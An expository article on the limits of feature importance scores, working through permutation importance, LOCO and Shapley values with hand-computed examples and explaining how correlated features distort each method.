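# The limits of feature importance scores and of optimising a single objective

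## What an importance score measures

A feature importance score measures how much the predictions of a statistical or machine learning model depend on one input. Analysts compute these scores because they usually cannot work this out by inspecting the model. A modern model may pass its inputs through millions of arithmetic steps, and no single step corresponds to the effect of age or income. Doctors use the scores to see which blood values drive a predicted risk, and auditors use them to check whether a model that predicts reoffending relies on race or sex.

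People variously take a high importance score to mean that the model depends on the input, that the input carries information about the outcome, or that changing the input would change the outcome. Often one of these is true and another is false. Developers also train models to minimise a single number, which seldom covers everything that the people affected by a model want from it. An importance score calculated from that number leaves out the same things.

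### Features, loss and training

A feature is an input variable, also called a covariate or predictor. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) uses a well-known data set on bicycle hire that covers 731 days. Each day has 12 features, such as temperature, humidity and day of the week, and one outcome, the number of bicycles rented. A model is a function f that predicts a day's outcome, Y, from its features, X.

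A loss is a number that measures how wrong a prediction is. A common choice is squared error. If the model predicts 4,000 bicycle rentals and the actual number is 4,500, the error is 500 and the loss is 250,000. The model's overall loss is the average over all days. A training algorithm searches models of a given kind and returns the one with the lowest average loss it can find on a data set. Ewald and colleagues trained a random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees. On test data, its typical error (the square root of the average squared error) was 623 rentals.

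A global score describes the model as a whole, and a local score describes a single prediction. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, explain the difference with a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results. The coefficient is a natural global score, and the coefficient times the feature's value is a natural local score. However, this local score implicitly compares the value with zero, which may be an arbitrary baseline. In their example of a model that uses height, weight and gender, a man's gender gets a local score of 0 if the data set codes men as 0 and −10 if it codes men as 1, even though both versions make the same predictions. Comparing each feature's value with the feature's average removes the discrepancy.

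### The formulas

Permutation importance leaves the model alone and damages the data. The analyst shuffles one feature's column of values across the cases, runs the trained model again, and notes how far the loss rises. Leo Breiman introduced the method in 2001 for random forests, as Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, recount (their title refers to the trouble that correlated features cause). In symbols:

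> PI(j) = E[ L(Y, f(X̃ⱼ, X₋ⱼ)) ] − E[ L(Y, f(X)) ]

E stands for the average over cases and L for the loss. X̃ⱼ is feature j after shuffling, and X₋ⱼ is all the other features with their true values. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) divides the two losses instead of subtracting them and calls the ratio model reliance. A ratio of 1 means shuffling makes no difference, and a ratio of 2 means it doubles the loss. In a small simulated task from the paper, a classifier trained on two features had a ratio of 3.47 for the first feature. A classifier trained without that feature necessarily had a ratio of 1 for it.

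Leave-one-covariate-out, or LOCO, deletes the feature and trains again:

> LOCO(j) = E[ L(Y, f₋ⱼ(X₋ⱼ)) ] − E[ L(Y, f(X)) ]

Here f₋ⱼ is the new model that the same training algorithm fits to the remaining features. It can make up for the missing feature as well as those features allow, whereas a model with a shuffled input cannot adapt. Because LOCO compares two models, Fisher and colleagues regard it as a measure of how necessary the feature is to the training algorithm, not of how much either model relies on it.

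The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among the players who earned it. Chen and colleagues picture a company whose profit depends on which employees turn up that day. Let the employees arrive one at a time, record how much the profit rises when employee j walks in, and average that rise over every possible order of arrival. With p players, and with v(S) for the payoff that a group S earns without the rest:

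> φ(j) = Σ over all groups S without j of [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

|S| is the number of players in the group. The fraction is the share of arrival orders in which exactly the members of S come before j, so the formula is the same average with equal terms collected. The number of groups doubles with every player added, and software therefore has to approximate the sum or use shortcuts that work for particular kinds of model.

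*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduces SHAP, which applies this formula to a single prediction. The features are the players, and v(S) is the model's average output given the values of the features in S. The scores add up to the difference between this prediction and the model's average prediction.

An analyst can also define v(S) as the accuracy achievable with the features in S, which makes the Shapley value a global score. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (2020) favours this approach over methods that remove at most one feature, such as permutation tests, because a feature's contribution may depend on which others are present.

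### One model worked by hand

Take the model f = 3·x1 + x2, and suppose that the outcome always equals 3·x1 + x2, so that the model predicts it exactly and its loss is zero. The two features are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and the loss is squared error. The scores below hold for any features of this kind. The arithmetic is easiest when each feature is either +1 or −1 with equal chance, which leaves four equally frequent cases:

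| x1 | x2 | Outcome Y | Best guess from x2 alone | Best guess from x1 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| −1 | 1 | −2 | 1 | −3 |
| −1 | −1 | −4 | −1 | −3 |

When x1 is shuffled, on average half the cases receive the value they already had, and their predictions stay right. The other half receive the opposite sign, which moves the prediction by 6 and produces a squared error of 36. The average squared error, 18, is the permutation importance of x1. A wrong sign on x2 moves the prediction by only 2, for a squared error of 4 in half the cases, so x2 scores 2. Hooker and Mentch prove that for linear models fitted by least squares, the importance per case, averaged over shuffles, is twice the squared coefficient times the feature's variance, which matches these figures. The ratio form of Fisher and colleagues is undefined here because it would divide by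 a loss of zero.

To compute LOCO for x1, we delete x1 and retrain the model. With x2 alone, the best model predicts the average outcome for each value of x2, listed in the fourth column. Each prediction is off by 3, so the loss rises from 0 to 9. Without x2, the predictions in the last column are off by 1, so the loss rises to 1. LOCO is therefore 9 for x1 and 1 for x2. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023) show in *Feature Importance* that, in general, LOCO equals the squared coefficient in a linear model with independent features of variance 1.

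Permutation importance is twice LOCO in this example. A model retrained without x1 predicts an average over the values x1 could take, so its error rises only because the information in x1 is missing. When x1 is shuffled, the original model loses the same information but also gives the shuffled value full weight, which adds an equal amount of squared error.

The local Shapley value of a feature is the average change in expected output when that feature becomes known, taken here over the two possible orders of x1 and x2. With neither feature known, the expected output is 0. If x1 becomes known first, the expected output changes from 0 to 3·x1. If x1 becomes known second, it changes from x2 to 3·x1 + x2. The change is 3·x1 in both orders, so the Shapley value of x1 is 3·x1. By the same steps, the Shapley value of x2 is x2. In the first row of the table, the scores are 3 and 1, which add up to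 the prediction of 4.

A local score can rank features in the opposite order from a global score. If the features vary continuously, a case with x1 = 0.2 and x2 = 1.5 has Shapley values of 0.6 and 1.5, so x2 contributes more to that prediction. Averaged over all cases, however, the squared Shapley values are 9 for x1 and 1 for x2. Shapley values with accuracy as the payoff are also 9 and 1. They add up to 10, which is the loss when no features are available and the best guess is 0.

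| Feature | Permutation importance | LOCO | Local Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 18 | 9 | 3·x1 |
| x2 | 2 | 1 | x2 |

Over all cases, every method ranks x1 above x2. This agreement depends on the features being independent, and it helps that their contributions add. When features are correlated, the methods can disagree. In Hooker and Mentch's simulation of ten independent features, permutation importance likewise ranked the features in the same order for random forests, neural networks and linear models.

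### Three questions behind one score

Which inputs a model uses depends only on its function f, not on the world outside it. In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) define a model as not using a feature if some function of the remaining features gives the same output for every possible input. They also define a local version, which requires the same output only for inputs close to a given case.

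Permutation importance detects a model's use of an input only where that use affects accuracy. Ewald and colleagues describe a model whose output is x1, although the outcome is unrelated to x1. If x1 and the outcome each have a variance of 1, the mean squared error is 2 before and after x1 is shuffled, because the predictions were useless to begin with. Permutation importance is therefore 0 for the only input the model uses. The local Shapley value is x1, because it is calculated from the model's output, not the outcome.

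*Which inputs carry information about the outcome?* This question is about the population the data came from, and a statistician could investigate it without any model. It has more than one version. A doctor who has measured several biomarkers may want to know which of them are associated with a disease, which means asking whether each feature Xⱼ and the outcome Y are dependent. Or the doctor may want to know whether a particular test is still necessary once the other results are in, which means asking whether Xⱼ and Y remain dependent given all the other features.

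A feature can have no association with an outcome on its own and still be associated with it given another feature. In an example from Ewald and colleagues, x1 and x2 are independent fair coin flips, and Y is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Knowing one flip leaves the probability that Y is 1 at one half, so neither flip alone is associated with Y. Knowing both determines Y, so each is indispensable once the other is known. Ewald and colleagues conclude that no single score can inform an analyst about more than one type of association at once.

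Raskutti and colleagues also define importance in terms of prediction, as the increase in the lowest attainable loss when the feature is unavailable. LOCO estimates this quantity, which depends on the kind of model as well as the data. In the coin-flip example, a purely linear model gains nothing from either feature, so LOCO would be 0 for both, but a decision tree could use the two features together to predict perfectly.

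The question of which inputs would change the outcome if someone altered them is causal. Raskutti and colleagues express it using P(Y | do(Xⱼ = x)), the distribution the outcome Y would have if someone set feature j to x. A feature is causally irrelevant if this distribution is the same for every x.

In the bicycle data, permutation importance and LOCO both place the number of days since the start of data collection among the six most important features. This feature is informative and the model uses it, presumably because it stands in for the growth of the hire scheme, but nobody could usefully alter it. An analyst who entered a larger number would get a different forecast without changing how many bicycles customers rent. Shuffling and SHAP both intervene in this limited sense. As Chen and colleagues explain for one widely used form of Shapley scores, the intervention changes the values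 fed into the model, not the real quantities they represent.

Even perfect prediction does not establish whether the features cause the outcome. In the earlier example, f = 3·x1 + x2 with normally distributed features, suppose that the outcome comes first. Y is normal with mean 0 and variance 10, x1 is 0.3·Y plus independent normal noise with mean 0 and variance 0.1, and x2 is Y − 3·x1. The two features are still independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and Y still equals 3·x1 + x2. The data have the same distribution as before, so every score is unchanged. But x1 and x2 are now consequences of Y, and changing either would not affect Y. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025), which proposes another family of scores, similarly warns that with observational data a model may omit variables that matter, and that analysts should be careful about reading its scores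 as causal effects.

Verdinelli and Wasserman make much the same distinctions under other names. They use algorithmic importance for a feature's role in a fitted model, population importance for its role in the process that generated the data, and causal importance for claims about what would have happened otherwise. Raskutti and colleagues go further and argue that researchers should not benchmark two scoring methods against each other unless both target the same notion of relevance.

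### The units of a score

Permutation importance and LOCO are differences between two losses, so their units depend on the loss the analyst chose. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) defines LOCO without specifying the loss, and the choice varies in practice. *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016), which proposed LOCO under that name, measured it in absolute error. For the bicycle data, that would give a score in rentals per day, while squared error gives one in squared rentals, which is hard to interpret. Dividing squared-error scores by the variance of the outcome makes them easier to understand. In the worked example that variance is 10, so LOCO scores of 9 and 1 become 90% and 10% of the variation in Y. SHAP scores for a single prediction avoid the issue because they have the same unit as the prediction.

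Under absolute error, both methods give scores of 3 and 1 for the four cases in the table, so x1's score is three times the other feature's instead of nine times. In other examples, changing the loss can also change the ranking. Whatever its unit, a score of this kind reflects only what the loss measures. If the loss measures error in the city's total rentals, a feature that helps to predict only which stations will run out of bicycles has an importance of zero.

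## What goes wrong when a correlated feature is shuffled or removed

In the worked example, where the two features were independent, permutation importance and LOCO both ranked x1 above x2. Real features are seldom independent. For example, tall people tend to be heavier, and warm days tend to be sunny. When two features are correlated, shuffling one can give it a score that is much too high, while removing it and retraining the model can give it a score close to zero.

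### Rows that never occur

Suppose a table of patients has one column for sex and another for pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy column reassigns its values without regard to sex. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019) point out in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* that the model then has to make predictions for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, add the examples of retired children and people who finished high school before they were born.

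Shuffling a correlated feature can create rows unlike any in the training data. The model still makes a prediction for such a row, but it is extrapolating, so the prediction depends on how the learning algorithm happens to fill regions without data. Permutation importance counts the resulting errors towards the shuffled feature's score. The score therefore reflects both the information the feature carried and errors the model makes only where it had no training data.

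Ordinary numerical features have the same problem in a milder form. If two features each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, the difference between their values within the same row has a standard deviation of 0.45. Shuffling one feature raises this to 1.41, about three times as much. Many of the new rows combine a high value of one feature with a low value of the other, a combination that is rare in the training data.

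### A simulation with a known answer

To measure the damage, Hooker and colleagues generated data from an equation they chose themselves:

> y = x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 + x5 + 0·x6 + 0.5·x7 + 0.8·x8 + 1.2·x9 + 1.5·x10 + noise

Every feature is uniform between 0 and 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The features are independent except for x1 and x2, which Hooker and colleagues linked with a Gaussian copula. They drew pairs of correlated normal variables and converted each variable to the uniform scale, with the correlation parameter set to 0 in one version and 0.9 in the other. Since x3, x4 and x5 have the same coefficient as x1 and x2, their scores show what x1 and x2 should each get.

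Hooker and colleagues fitted a random forest, a neural network with one hidden layer of 20 units, and a linear model to data sets of 2,000 observations. They ranked the features by permutation importance and averaged the ranks over repeated simulations (50 according to the text, 10 according to a caption). All the models ranked independent features in the correct order. With the correlation at 0.9, the linear model still did so, but the forests and networks ranked x1 and x2 above x3, x4 and x5, and frequently above x9, whose coefficient is 20% larger.

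A further experiment lowered the coefficients of x1 and x2 to 0.8 and varied their correlation and the sample size, which ranged from 100 to 5,000 observations. In small samples, even a modest correlation made x1 and x2 rank above the more influential x3, x4 and x5. More data corrected this when the correlation was weak. When it was strong, more data helped, but the pair's average rank, counted from the least important feature, never fell below 5. The correct average is 4, because x1, x2 and x8 share ranks 3 to 5.

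These errors matter in variable selection. Some analysts train a forest, drop the feature with the lowest score, and repeat until few features remain. Hooker and colleagues warn that this procedure can keep a group of correlated features that add little to one another and discard stronger features.

### Why forests and networks go wrong

Hooker and colleagues traced the mechanism in a smaller problem, where the outcome is x1 plus a little noise. The other feature, x2, has no effect on the outcome but has a correlation of 0.9 with x1. They trained 100 forests on 200 points each. On a plot of x1 against x2, the points lie along the diagonal, and the corners where one feature is high and the other low are almost empty.

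A decision tree cuts this plot into rectangles and predicts, for each, the average outcome of the training points inside it. Some cuts use x2, because it is nearly as informative as x1 and a random forest offers each cut only a random selection of the features. If a case has low values of both features and the shuffle gives it a high x2, it moves to a corner of the plot with no training points. Every rectangle contains some training points, so the one covering this corner must extend beyond it. In some trees it extends to the points where both features are low, and the prediction stays low and correct. In others it extends to the points where both are high, and the prediction is high although x1, the only feature that matters, has not changed. The forest's average falls between these predictions, and the resulting error is counted as the importance of x2, even though x2 has no effect on the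 outcome.

This explains how a useless feature can get a high score, but not why both scores rise in the ten-feature simulation, where both correlated features affect the outcome. Hooker and colleagues add that the sum of two features varies more when they move together. The pair then accounts for more of the outcome's variation, and the trees split on the two features more often.

Neural networks fail differently. Hooker and colleagues trained 100 networks on the two-feature problem and found that the networks' predictions differed much more away from the diagonal than near it. Shuffling moves some rows into the empty corners, where fluctuations in a single network's predictions increase its error and therefore the importance score.

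Later work confirms the result for forests more clearly than the one for networks. Borgonovo and colleagues repeated the ten-feature simulation with 2,000 observations and 50 replications. Their forest again inflated the scores of the correlated pair, but their network gave the pair almost the same scores as when the features were independent. That network explained 99% of the variance in new data, compared with 85% for the forest. A network that fits a linear function this closely probably continues it in a nearly straight line where there are no data. *Challenges in Variable Importance Ranking Under Correlation* (Liang, Jemielita and colleagues, 2024) tested forests on 1,000 simulated data sets for each setting and also found inflated ranks. When the coefficient of x1 was set to zero, its rank was too high at correlations of about 0.5 and above.

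### Why the linear model escapes

The linear model's immunity follows from Theorem 1 of Hooker and colleagues, the formula behind the permutation scores in the worked example. Suppose shuffling changes feature j in case i from xᵢⱼ to x̃ᵢⱼ. The terms for all the other features stay the same, so the prediction moves by the coefficient βⱼ times the difference. The squared error of that case rises by

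> βⱼ²·(xᵢⱼ − x̃ᵢⱼ)² + 2·(yᵢ − f(xᵢ))·βⱼ·(xᵢⱼ − x̃ᵢⱼ)

The errors of a least-squares fit sum to zero and are uncorrelated with every feature, so the second term vanishes when we add up the cases and average over shuffles. The squared difference in the first term averages twice the feature's variance. The score is therefore 2·βⱼ² times the variance of feature j, and no other feature appears in it. In the simulation, x1 to x5 each have a coefficient of 1 and a variance of 1/12, so each scores about 0.167 whatever the correlation between features.

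A linear model extends the same flat surface into the empty corners, and the true relationship in this simulation is flat there too, which protects the model from extrapolation errors. It loses this protection once it multiplies features together. Borgonovo and colleagues fitted a linear regression with such products to a well-known data set on house prices in 506 districts of Boston. It was their most accurate model on test data, explaining 92% of the variance. Yet the feature for land zoned for large plots had a permutation importance of about 220, while the variance of the house prices is only 84. When they shuffled the feature in a way that kept the rows realistic, its importance fell to 0.72. Extrapolation barely affected a random forest on the same data. The harm from shuffling therefore depends on both the correlation and the shape of the fitted function outside the data.

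### Removing the feature instead

LOCO avoids impossible rows, because the retrained model sees only real cases with one column missing. Correlation affects it in another way. Take the model

> Y = β·X1 + θ·X2 + ε

where ε is noise that averages zero whatever the values of the features. Without X1, the best prediction replaces it with the value that X2 leads us to expect, E[X1 | X2]. The prediction becomes β·E[X1 | X2] + θ·X2, and its error is β·(X1 − E[X1 | X2]) + ε. The full model's error was ε alone. The average squared error therefore rises by

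> LOCO = β² · E[(X1 − E[X1 | X2])²]

A feature's LOCO importance is its squared coefficient times the part of its variance that the other feature does not predict. For normal features with variance 1 and correlation ρ, that part is 1 − ρ². At a correlation of 0.9, X2 predicts 81% of the variance of X1 and leaves 19%. With the coefficient of 3 from the worked example, LOCO importance falls from 9 to 9 × 0.19 = 1.71, while permutation importance stays at 18.

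| Correlation of x1 and x2 | Variance of x1 that x2 does not predict | LOCO of x1 | Permutation importance of x1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 9 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 6.75 | 18 |
| 0.9 | 19% | 1.71 | 18 |
| 0.99 | 2% | 0.18 | 18 |
| 1 | 0% | 0 | 18 |

The two scores can rank features differently. If we add an independent feature x3 with variance 1 and a coefficient of 1.5, its LOCO is 2.25, higher than x1's 1.71, but its permutation importance is 4.5, a quarter of x1's.

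In the last row of the table, x2 is a perfect duplicate of x1 and LOCO is zero. Verdinelli and Wasserman regard this as technically correct, since dropping a duplicate costs no accuracy. Their worry is that a reader will conclude that the prediction does not depend on x1. An analyst who discarded every feature with a low LOCO could also discard both copies, and with them everything they had in common. At a correlation of 0.9, the LOCO scores of x1 and x2 are 1.71 and 0.19, which together make 1.90. Removing both features at once raises the loss by 15.4. The missing 13.5 is information that both features carry, and neither score includes any of it. (Shapley values do divide it between the features, with difficulties of their own.)

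Hooker and colleagues say the most reliable check they know for such sharing is to remove or shuffle features in pairs and then retrain the model. They note that no combination of single-feature scores can replace it. But each pair requires a new model, and the number of pairs grows quickly, from 45 for ten features to 4,950 for a hundred.

The choice between shuffling and retraining also matters in real data. Hooker and colleagues used a random forest to predict the logarithm of hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features. Temperature ranked high in the forest's own permutation score, but low when they shuffled the temperature column and then trained a new forest. This is probably because the new forest could get much of the same information from season, month and a separate "feels like" temperature. They note that an analyst who screened features with the forest's own score might have kept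 temperature and dropped the year.

Retraining can also mislead a test of whether a feature carries extra information. Hooker and colleagues added noise features to their simulation. Each had a correlation of 0.7 with one of the ten original features but added no information beyond those ten. A test at the 5% level should declare such features important in about 5% of trials. When they shuffled the noise features and retrained, the error rate was much higher in many settings, and it rose with the number of noise features. Shuffling had destroyed the noise features' correlation with the rest of the table, which changed how well the new forest learned. When they used replacement values that preserved the correlation, the error rate fell to about 5%.

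### Keeping the shuffled rows realistic

An analyst can instead use conditional permutation, which replaces a feature's values with others that are plausible given the rest of the row. In Fisher and colleagues' version, called conditional model reliance, the analyst predicts the feature from all the other features and then shuffles only the prediction errors. Suppose the other features predict a height of 180 cm for a man who is 184 cm tall, and 165 cm for a woman who is 162 cm tall. Swapping their errors gives him a height of 177 cm and her a height of 169 cm, both of which are plausible.

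Adding an error taken from another row can produce an impossible value. Borgonovo and colleagues give an example with two features that lie between 0 and 1 and have a correlation of 0.95. If the predicted value is 0.97 and the borrowed error is 0.1, the new value is 1.07, which is out of range. To avoid this, they use each feature's ranks to convert it to a normal distribution, exchange the errors on that scale, and convert back. They prove that the new rows have the same distribution as the real ones if a Gaussian copula describes how the features depend on each other. The ten-feature simulation meets this condition by construction, but real data may not.

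Even with perfect replacement values, conditional permutation cannot recover the score a feature would have without correlation. Hooker and colleagues show that, for a linear model, the conditional permutation score is 2·β² times the variance in the feature that the other features do not predict. For x1 in the table, at a correlation of 0.9, the score is 3.42, twice the LOCO score, and a perfect duplicate again scores zero. They prove more generally that under squared error, conditional permutation and the retraining methods all target the same quantity. Conditional permutation avoids retraining the original model, but the analyst must build another model to predict the feature.

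Knockoff variables, which Barber and Candès introduced in 2015, are synthetic copies of the features. The analyst generates them without looking at the outcome, and swapping a feature for its knockoff must leave the joint distribution of the table unchanged. Ideally, a knockoff depends as little as possible on its original. Liang and colleagues prove a limit for two normal features. If the correlation ρ between the features is at most 0.5, each knockoff can be uncorrelated with its original. Above that, the standard construction produces a correlation of 2ρ − 1, which is 0.8 when ρ is 0.9. The knockoff of one feature has to be as correlated with the other feature as the original is, and two variables that are both so strongly correlated with a third cannot be uncorrelated with each other. In Liang and colleagues' simulations, the ranks of correlated features dropped once the correlation passed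 0.5.

Liang and colleagues interpret this as a failure of the knockoff construction, which seems too harsh. A fresh value of x1, drawn at random from its distribution given x2, would have a correlation of 0.9² = 0.81 with the original. When features are highly correlated, a realistic replacement can't differ much from the original value. A more practical weakness of knockoffs is that the analyst has to know or estimate the joint distribution of all the features. In the Boston data, a knockoff method reduced the score of 220 only to 54, while the rank-based exchange of errors reduced it to 0.72.

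### Removing the effect of correlation

Some analysts want a score that correlation does not lower. Verdinelli and Wasserman recommend dividing LOCO by the part of the feature's variance that the other features do not predict. In the example, 1.71 / 0.19 gives 9, the squared coefficient. For a perfect duplicate the ratio is zero divided by zero, and for a near duplicate the analyst divides one tiny, uncertain estimate by another. In nonlinear models the correction often reduces the effect of correlation without eliminating it.

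Verdinelli and Wasserman (2021), in *Decorrelated Variable Importance*, went further and defined a decorrelated LOCO. It is the value that LOCO would have if the feature and the others kept their own distributions but were independent of each other:

> ψ₀ = ∫∫ (μ(x, z) − μ₀(z))² p(x) p(z) dx dz

Here x is the feature, z is all the other features, μ(x, z) is the expected outcome, and μ₀(z) is the average of μ(x, z) over all values of x, whether or not they occur together with z. For a linear model, ψ₀ is the squared coefficient times the feature's variance, so ψ₀ for x1 is 9 at any correlation.

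The formula also requires the expected outcome for combinations that never occur. Verdinelli and Wasserman say that estimates of ψ₀ can be poor in practice because of extrapolation error, and they report wide confidence intervals. Borgonovo and colleagues prove that, for a model that predicts perfectly under squared error, ordinary permutation importance is exactly twice ψ₀. Decorrelated LOCO thus estimates the same quantity as shuffling, up to a factor of two, and also requires data that do not exist. To make estimation easier, Verdinelli and Wasserman assume that the outcome depends on x in a simple way, for example linearly, and use this assumption to fill in the missing data. In their later comparison of LOCO and Shapley values, they call correcting for correlation "a Faustian bargain" because it introduces other biases.

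Fröhlich, Durst and Behr (2025), in *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting*, intervene earlier, during training. Their first example has five normal features, and the outcome is x1 + x2 plus noise. The correlation between x1 and x2 is 0.5, and every other pair has a correlation of 0.8. A random forest's built-in score, which adds up how much each feature's cuts reduce the error, ranked the three features that play no part in the outcome above x1 and x2 on average over 1,000 runs. Each of those three has a correlation of 0.92 with the sum x1 + x2, while x1 and x2 each have a correlation of only 0.87 with it, so the three are better predictors when features are taken one at a time. Shuffling more carefully after training cannot fully correct a forest that has learned to rely on them.

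Fröhlich and colleagues' method, losaw, reweights the training cases whenever a tree considers splitting on a feature. Cases count for more when their value for that feature is surprising given the other features, which makes the feature roughly independent of the rest in the weighted data. A setting limits how far the weights can concentrate on a few cases. Stronger weighting separates real features from useless ones better but makes the predictions less accurate. The method consistently improved the importance scores in their simulations with forests and neural networks.

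Weights can only emphasise surprising cases that are in the data, and there are none when one feature perfectly duplicates another. The method also produces a new model, so it cannot help an auditor who has to examine one already in use.

### The case for testing impossible inputs

Someone auditing a model might defend plain shuffling. The model returns an output even for an unrealistic combination of features, such as a pregnant man, and it is legitimate to ask how much that output depends on one input. Hooker and colleagues distinguish this kind of "model audit", which summarises how a fixed model behaves, from their own aim of learning about the relationship that produced the data. For an audit of f = 3·x1 + x2, a permutation importance of 18 for x1 accurately describes the model, however strongly x1 and x2 are correlated.

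The papers on the ten-feature simulation disagree about the correct importance score for x1. Hooker and colleagues judge scores against the coefficients, so they count the linear model's 0.167 as correct. Borgonovo and colleagues judge them against the conditional score, which falls to 0.033 when the correlation is 0.9, so by their standard 0.167 is five times as high as it should be. No experiment can settle this, because an analyst has to decide whether the score should describe the formula or the information that only x1 supplies.

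Some audits need to measure how much a model's formula depends on a feature. Suppose a lending model uses both race and a postcode that almost determines race. LOCO and conditional permutation would give race a score near zero, even if its coefficient were large, and an auditor who relied on them would wrongly clear the model. Shuffling would reveal the dependence. Correlations can also disappear after training. If two thermometers in a factory have always agreed and one fails, the model will receive mismatched readings like those that shuffling creates.

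The defence is weaker for the size of a score. The 220 in the Boston regression is correct for the fitted formula, but it comes almost entirely from houses that do not exist and reveals little about how the model treats real ones. Relying on unrealistic inputs also makes it possible to deceive auditors. Hooker and colleagues cite Slack and colleagues, who showed in 2020 that a developer can distort explanations, including those from SHAP, by changing only how a model behaves on inputs unlike the real data. A model could therefore discriminate in every decision about a real applicant and still appear harmless in an audit that relies on artificial ones.

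Auditors can check for this problem by comparing the model's predictions before and after the shuffle. In the Boston regression, Borgonovo and colleagues found that free shuffling produced a long tail of extreme predictions, most of which disappeared when they kept the rows realistic.

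## How Shapley values divide credit between correlated features

In the example with a correlation of 0.9, the LOCO scores of x1 and x2 left out the 13.5 that the two features share. Shapley values with accuracy as the payoff include it by adding half to each feature's LOCO score, so x1 scores 1.71 + 6.75 = 8.46 and x2 scores 0.19 + 6.75 = 6.94. The scores now add up to the full total, but x2 seems nearly as important as x1, even though x1's coefficient is three times as large.

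Verdinelli and Wasserman doubt that dividing the shared part solves the problem of correlation. They consider an outcome that depends only on x1, in a table where every other feature is an exact copy of x1. The Shapley value of x1 is then its squared coefficient divided by the number of features. If the coefficient is 3 and there are ten features, the value falls from 9 to 0.9, and each of the nine copies also scores 0.9. They also question why a score should depend on how well every possible subset of the features predicts the outcome, since most subsets predict poorly. A LOCO score of 7.2 means that error rises by 7.2 when the feature is dropped, but they see no comparable meaning in a Shapley value of 7.2.

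Two versions of SHAP, a method for explaining single predictions, can give different scores for the same model and the same case.

### Two rules for unknown features

The Shapley formula requires v(S), the payoff when only the features in S are present. A model cannot run with an input missing, so the software uses a rule to choose many different values for the missing features and averages the resulting predictions.

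The marginal rule draws values for the unknown features from the whole data set, regardless of the known ones. The conditional rule draws values that are plausible given the known features. If we know that a man is 190 cm tall but don't know his weight, the marginal rule fills in the weights of people of all heights, while the conditional rule fills in the weights of people about 190 cm tall. Many papers call the marginal rule interventional and the conditional rule observational.

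For example, the model f = x1 ignores x2, but the two features have a correlation of 0.9. Both are standard normal (mean 0, variance 1), and the case to explain is x1 = x2 = 2, for which the model predicts 2. When x1 is unknown and x2 = 2, the expected value of x1 is still 0 under the marginal rule, but 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 under the conditional rule.

| Known features | v(S), marginal rule | v(S), conditional rule |
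|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x1 only | 2 | 2 |
| x2 only | 0 | 1.8 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |

Under the marginal rule, x1 adds 2 whether it comes first or second, and x2 adds nothing, so the scores are 2 and 0. Under the conditional rule, x1 adds 2 if it comes first but only 0.2 if it comes second, which averages 1.1. x2 adds 1.8 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, which averages 0.9. Both pairs of scores add up to the prediction of 2, but the conditional rule assigns almost half of it to x2, which the model doesn't use.

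For any model f = β₁·x1 + β₂·x2 with standard normal features and correlation ρ, the same steps give the conditional score

> φ₁ = β₁·x1 + ½·ρ·(β₂·x1 − β₁·x2)

The first term is the marginal score. The second term is the credit that correlation moves from x2 to x1, or from x1 to x2 if the term is negative. In the example, the second term is −0.9. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) uses a model with coefficients of 1, 2 and 3, and a case where all three features equal 1. If only the second and third features are correlated, at 0.9, their conditional scores are 2.45 and 2.55 instead of 2 and 3.

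The transfer can also produce nonzero scores when there seems to be nothing to explain. Suppose that x1 = 0 and x2 = 0.5 in the model f = x1. The prediction is 0, which is the average, and x1, the only feature the model uses, is also at its average. The marginal scores are both 0, but the conditional scores are −0.225 for x1 and 0.225 for x2. Someone who knew only x2 would expect a prediction of 0.45, and learning x1 would bring the estimate back to 0. The conditional scores describe these changes in expectation, which depend on the data as well as the model.

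Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional rule. Their general-purpose algorithm, Kernel SHAP, computes marginal values instead because it assumes, for simplicity, that features are independent, as Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum explain in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019). An early SHAP algorithm for tree-based models tried to estimate conditional values from the number of training cases in each branch, but the developers later changed the package's tree explainer to the marginal rule. A reader therefore can't tell from the term "SHAP value" alone which rule produced a score.

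### Impossible inputs and unused features

In the example, the marginal rule pairs x1 = 2 with values of x2 that rarely occur with it. This is harmless because the model doesn't use x2. A model that uses both features would have to extrapolate to such pairs, as it does when one feature's values are shuffled.

Suppose instead that x2 is an exact copy of x1, and compare f = x1 with g = 3·x1 − 2·x2. The two models make the same prediction on every real case, so no amount of such data could distinguish them. When both features equal 2, the marginal scores are 2 and 0 for f, but 6 and −4 for g. The conditional scores are 1 and 1 for both models. The marginal scores correctly reflect the difference between the formulas, although that difference has never affected a prediction.

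Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, describe a common case in which an analyst adds a third feature that is the product of the first two. When the software holds the first two at their true values and draws the third at random, the third will almost certainly not equal their product, but the explanation still uses the model's prediction for that impossible row.

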